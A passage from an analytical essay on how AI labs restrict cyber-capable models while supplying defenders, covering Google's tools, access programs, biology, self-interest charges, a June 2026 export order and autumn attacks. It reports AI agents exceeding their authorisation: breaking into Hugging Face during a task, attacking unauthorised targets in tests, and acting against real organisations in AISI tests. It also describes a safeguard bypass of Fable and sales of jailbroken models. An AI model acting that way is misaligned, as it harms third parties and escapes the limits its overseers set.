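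A less restricted model can also cause harm without a malicious user. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on an assigned task. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that OpenAI trained its newest cyber model to attack only targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it by surrounding a hard task with easy but forbidden targets. Without extra safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went beyond the authorised targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations.

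### Google's tools for defenders

After its 2023 framework, Google put more weight on tools and policy than on deciding who should have a model. Google's *Secure, Empower, Advance* (2024) warned that some AI rules would "bind the hands of cyber defenders" but not those of attackers, who would ignore them. Its examples were rules that limit the use of AI in critical infrastructure or let users opt out of AI security functions.

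Google also argued that AI would help defenders more than attackers overall, because every attacker already has some skill, while many small organisations have no security expertise and so have more to gain. This argument is plausible for existing attackers, but weaker against the worry in Amodei's testimony that AI would give dangerous skills to people who currently lack them. It also depends on small organisations adopting the new tools, and many already struggle to patch their systems.

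The paper came with a defence initiative. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Warns Unfair AI Rules Could Empower Hackers, Harming Defense* lists $2 million in research grants and partnerships, support for 17 start-ups, cybersecurity training, and a free tool that helps detect malware by identifying file types.

Google's later work dealt more directly with the patching bottleneck. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, wrote that AI tools such as Google's Big Sleep could find unknown flaws even in well-tested software, and that people alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up. They announced CodeMender, an AI agent that looks for a flaw's underlying cause and writes a patch. Other agents then criticise the patch and check that it breaks nothing. They also announced SAIF 2.0, which extends the 2023 framework to AI agents. Under it, each agent should have a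 human controller, limited powers and observable actions.

Popa and Flynn (2025) reported in *Introducing CodeMender* that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. It reduced the work for human researchers, who still reviewed every patch. Google also used it to rewrite parts of libwebp, an image library, so that attackers could no longer exploit a whole class of memory errors. Attackers had used one such error against iPhones. This kind of rewriting especially supports the buying-time argument, because it also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

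By July 2026, Google was also restricting a model, giving Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber only to governments and trusted partners through CodeMender. Google said that the technology is dual-use and that the limits would give frontline defenders "a head start" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had not published its selection criteria, which makes it hard for security teams to know whether they could qualify. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes a similar offer, the Fairwind Program, for selected cloud customers, government agencies and security companies.

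### Who can use the strongest models now?

By late 2026, the labs' designs had become more similar. Anthropic had replaced its hand-picked list with an application process, and OpenAI was releasing its strongest cyber model to a small group first.

| Lab | Restricted model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Approved organisations; approved individuals at the lowest tier |
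| OpenAI | GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval for this model |
| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted defenders first, from September 2026 |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2. Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming flaws. An independent researcher can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with permission, and allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and flight software, and allows up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access with the US government. Anthropic now mainly restricts what approved users may do with Mythos, whereas in April it mainly restricted who could have it.

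OpenAI lets individuals apply for Blue but not for Red, and its newest general models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards under Blue. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of customers because it feared that malicious users could greatly strengthen their attacks with the model. OpenAI planned to extend it to all Red customers within weeks.

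### Biology

The labs' defensive work in biology appears much smaller. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets researchers apply for adjusted safeguards when the public ones block legitimate work. This helps vetted scientists, but it does not itself produce a vaccine or a way to detect outbreaks.

OpenAI has gone somewhat further. In its June 2025 article on biology, it said it was working on access for vetted institutions and planning a biodefence summit. Later that year it invested in the start-ups Valthos, which builds software for identifying biological threats and updating countermeasures, and Red Queen Bio, which works on defences against AI-enabled biological threats. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has helped vaccine researchers, though Google built it for biology in general.

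The buying-time argument is harder to apply here because biological defences spread slowly. A software vendor can send a finished patch to millions of machines overnight at almost no cost, and can usually withdraw it if it causes trouble. A vaccine has to go through trials in people, and then factories have to make every dose and health workers have to give it to people who agree to take it. A vaccine also protects against only one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker could choose another.

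Covid-19 vaccines took far longer to test and manufacture than to design. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design within two days of the virus's genetic sequence becoming public in January 2020, but no regulator authorised a fully tested Covid vaccine until that December. Even an AI that was much better at designing vaccines could have saved only a little of that time unless it also sped up testing and manufacturing. A lead of 6 to 12 months might be long enough to patch a browser several times, but it would barely be long enough to get one vaccine authorised for a disease that scientists had already identified.

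Amodei argued in his January 2026 essay that a disease can spread by itself, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across a large population. He was more hopeful that defence could keep up in cybersecurity. This difference gives the labs a stronger reason to restrict biological capabilities for longer, and to support defences that don't depend on knowing the disease in advance, such as cleaner indoor air. Cleaning indoor air, however, requires installing equipment building by building.

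## Are the labs' two positions consistent?

Critics who call the labs inconsistent may mean that the two positions contradict each other, that the companies argue for whatever benefits them, or that the strategy does not work. Each charge needs different evidence, because a self-interested company can be right about a danger and a coherent plan can still fail.

Labs can consistently restrict some users while equipping others, just as hospitals give morphine to patients without selling it to the public. The labs claim that the harm depends on who has the model. They would contradict themselves if they said both that nobody could use a model safely and that defenders should use it. For the plan to work, a lab must be able to tell defenders from attackers reasonably well, attackers must not already have equally capable tools, and defenders must use their lead to fix weaknesses. If any of these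 assumptions is false, the labs are wrong about the facts, but their two positions are still consistent.

Some of the apparent contradiction also comes from treating different labs' views as one position. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its strongest model to only a few partners, and OpenAI argued against doing that. It would be a more serious inconsistency for one company to call a capability rare when it wants to restrict it and common when it wants to sell it, which Anthropic came close to doing in June 2026.

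### Self-interest

In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, denied the charge. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, said some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and were stoking fears of human extinction to get rules that would hurt it.

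The accusation is plausible, because a large company can afford mandatory testing more easily than a small one, and limits on open weights would remove free competitors. But LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving away the weights of its Llama models and stood to lose from such limits, so he had an interest too. OpenAI also later proposed exempting all but the most expensive models from catastrophic-risk assessments, which would have spared most small developers, though perhaps not Meta.

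Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar charge against Anthropic in April 2026, after it announced Mythos Preview. He called its approach "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and are about to drop it on them, then selling them a bomb shelter. A week earlier, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model for security work, to vetted users. Altman's charge applies to OpenAI as well, although OpenAI planned to admit many more people than Anthropic did.

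The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cited a Financial Times report, based on several unnamed people, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. A capacity shortage may well have been part of the reason in April. But it would not explain why Anthropic kept restricting only Mythos after June, when it started selling Fable 5, which runs on the same base model, to the public.

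Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had filed paperwork to list its shares. A reputation for having the most powerful model is worth a lot to such a company. But some of its precautions are bad for business. For example, it keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to investigate ways around the safeguards, which it admits has hurt it with customers. Motives alone can't settle the matter, so it is more useful to ask whether Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed.

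### Was the restricted capability rare?

If cheap models could already do what Mythos Preview did, withholding it gained little time, whatever Anthropic's reasons. Stanislav Fort, the founder of the security company AISLE, tested this within days of the announcement. Anthropic had showcased a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave the relevant piece of code to eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight, and all eight spotted the flaw. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

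Fort acknowledged that this task was much easier than the one Mythos had done. His models received the one function that contained the flaw, along with some context, while Mythos had to search a whole project. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one of the eight models worked out the full problem, even with a hint about where to look.

A reader then suggested testing the *repaired* FreeBSD code. Fort gave it to six of the models, three times each. Only one recognised it as safe every time, and three wrongly reported a flaw on every attempt. A model that reports a flaw in both versions has not shown that it understands the flaw, and at scale it would overwhelm maintainers with false reports. Fort replied that this is why the system around the model matters, since it can choose what to examine and discard bad findings. AISLE sells such a system, so it benefits if customers believe the model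 matters less.

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test, described in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the whole file containing each flaw and asked them to find a vulnerability, without describing the flaw. Semgrep ran each model eight times on each of the two files, and none of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. When Semgrep provided only the relevant function, the three closed models identified the general nature of the FreeBSD flaw every time.

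Narrowing the search therefore seems to explain much of AISLE's result. Even Semgrep's test was easier than real discovery, because the models knew which file to read. Fort answers that a good system can do the narrowing automatically and run cheap models over everything. That plan is reasonable, but the system would also have to handle false alarms from thousands of functions that have no flaws, and his eight-model test did not measure how well it would do that.

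Vidoc Security, another security company, sided with AISLE, arguing in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that the capability was already public and that defenders should prepare for this. But according to The Decoder, Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD finding in all three of Vidoc's attempts, while GPT-5.4 missed it in all three.

These tests mainly concern finding flaws, while Anthropic's case for restriction depended heavily on Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had done this with flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Fort asked his models to reason about an attack but did not have them build one, and he accepted that Mythos might have a real lead in building attacks. Mythos also outperformed GPT-5.5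 on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how far models get in turning known browser flaws into attacks. Mythos reached the most serious level on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two.

The lead was smaller in another kind of hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has them attack simulated, undefended company networks, starting from inside the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one network in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be due to chance. Mythos also completed a second network, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

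OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards, while Anthropic was still restricting Mythos Preview. So within weeks, Mythos had a close rival at breaking into a weakly protected network. Mythos probably had a larger advantage in building new attacks. Open models were also catching up. In July, AISI estimated that recent ones were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

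Results on real software varied as well. A May 2026 Mythos scan of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, found one low-severity vulnerability. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl and had requested the scan, called the publicity around the model a marketing stunt. AISLE later found six more vulnerabilities in the repaired code. Yet Mozilla credited Mythos with 271 of the 423 security bugs it fixed in Firefox in April. Curl is small and heavily checked, while a browser is enormous, so each result could be typical for that kind of program.

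### The June 2026 export-control order

Anthropic soon had to argue about rarity from the other side. The dispute lasted about three weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
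| 30 June | The government lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their technique led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so its reasoning is hard to judge.

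Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, argued that the capability on display was "widely available from other models" and that defenders used it every day. Anthropic later tested this and found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

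AISLE had made a similar argument about Mythos in April, that restricting one more model achieves little if people can already do the same thing with other models. Both arguments have the same weakness, because reproducing a known finding is easier than discovering it.

But AISLE and Anthropic were discussing different things. AISLE was discussing the discoveries that Anthropic had used to show how exceptional Mythos was. Anthropic was discussing what one bypass had extracted from Fable, and in the same post it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Both of Anthropic's claims can be true, because a model can produce some unexceptional results and still be exceptional at harder work.

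The harder question is whether the same bypass would have worked for more dangerous requests. Anthropic said that the bypass was narrow and that thousands of hours of testing had not produced a method that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. It also reported that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the order was a poor response to this bypass, but the government may still have been right to worry about a public model with Mythos's abilities behind its safeguards.

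Anthropic's position on government power was also more consistent than it might look. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts. It objected that this order met none of those conditions, so it could support the power and still oppose this use of it. Even so, a company can always find fault with the process when a decision goes against it. Anthropic's support for such a power will be more credible if it ever accepts an unwelcome decision reached through a proper process.

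After the order, Anthropic proposed a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The first criterion is how much more a user can do with the bypass than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. This is the marginal-risk test that critics had asked the labs to apply to open-weight models. It is a sensible standard, but Anthropic would have to accept it when it favors an open release as well as when it favors Fable.

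Anthropic called the work in the Amazon report routine defence, but its own safeguards were supposed to block some of that work. It sets Fable's filters to refuse many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. To resolve the dispute, it trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it admitted that the filter also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The settlement therefore took a widely available, mostly defensive capability away from Fable's users. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Anthropic also agreed to help develop standards for future models and to report malicious activity to the government.

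### Who counts as a defender?

Anthropic and the government must both decide who counts as a defender before they can equip any. The June order made nationality the test, which excluded even Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, Americans lost access too. When the government first eased the order, it restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove.

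Anthropic had just announced the international expansion of Project Glasswing. A European power company does the same protective work as an American one and often runs the same software, but it had to wait. Anthropic responded that it was working with the government to restore access for its international partners. It also wanted lasting rules that would give defenders certainty about which models they could use.

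OpenAI faced a similar restriction. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers after a government request, and described the regulatory environment as ad hoc. Two months earlier, OpenAI had objected to limiting such models to a few approved partners. OpenAI was responding to the government, so the limited release wasn't hypocritical, but it shows that a lab cannot promise broad access on its own authority.

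Fort worried that Anthropic's announcement would make defenders depend on one company's service for a critical capability, and discourage organisations from adopting tools they could already get. He advises building a good process around the models that are available, which maintainers can do even if the labs turn them away. Stenberg's experience with curl gives this advice some support, because AISLE found flaws there that Mythos had missed. The advice is less help to a small charity or a town council, which may have nobody to build the process.

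OpenAI's plan to work through intermediaries is meant for such organisations, and Anthropic now takes applications. Both measures do address the criticism that the labs favour large companies, but how well they do so depends on who gets approved. Outsiders could judge this better from rejection rates by country and size of organisation than from another list of well-known partners.

Approving only legitimate users does not remove all the danger either. AISI is a government testing body, and few users are more clearly legitimate. Yet in 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests. It later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack on the software supply chain, the shared components that other programs rely on.

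### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing. They ran it with cheap open models, or with hosted models that illegal resellers sell access to without the companies' permission.

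Restricting access to Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber does not stop attackers from using open models, whose weights anyone can already download. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many attackers were using older open models whose safeguards were easy to overcome. In one case, an AI agent with very basic instructions found and exploited a weakness at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes. OpenAI had warned in April that mid-tier models were good enough to do real harm, and the autumn attacks support that warning.

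The attacks carried out with older models don't show that restricting access was useless. Perhaps the attackers used those models because the labs had kept better ones from them, and the attacks would otherwise have been worse. Or perhaps the older models were cheap and good enough. The NCSC's account fits either explanation, since nobody knows what the attackers would have done with Mythos.

Resold access is a more direct problem for the labs, because a reseller hides the real user behind someone else's account. A company can still close these accounts when it finds them, and it is unclear how much of this trade involved the frontier labs' models. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had already reported in July that underground markets were selling AI models with their safeguards bypassed, along with AI-powered hacking services.

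The weaknesses the attackers used matter for the other half of the strategy. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of them was new, and the NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Most of these victims probably needed someone to install existing patches, remove forgotten passwords and watch the network, rather than a better model for discovering unknown flaws. AI might help with those jobs too.

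The attacks may have used no new flaws because the defenders' programmes let vendors fix hidden flaws first, leaving fewer for attackers to find. Attackers who can get in through old weaknesses also have little reason to look for new ones, which could explain the same result. The NCSC's annual report, launched three weeks earlier, doesn't establish which explanation is right. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in its core in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

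Fast patching creates its own problems. Johnson noted that US policymakers were dealing with outages that seemed to come partly from the rush to patch flaws found by AI. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because organisations could not yet rely on autonomous defensive systems. An attacker can let an unreliable agent try again after a failure, but a hospital can't tolerate failures as easily from an agent that changes its live systems.
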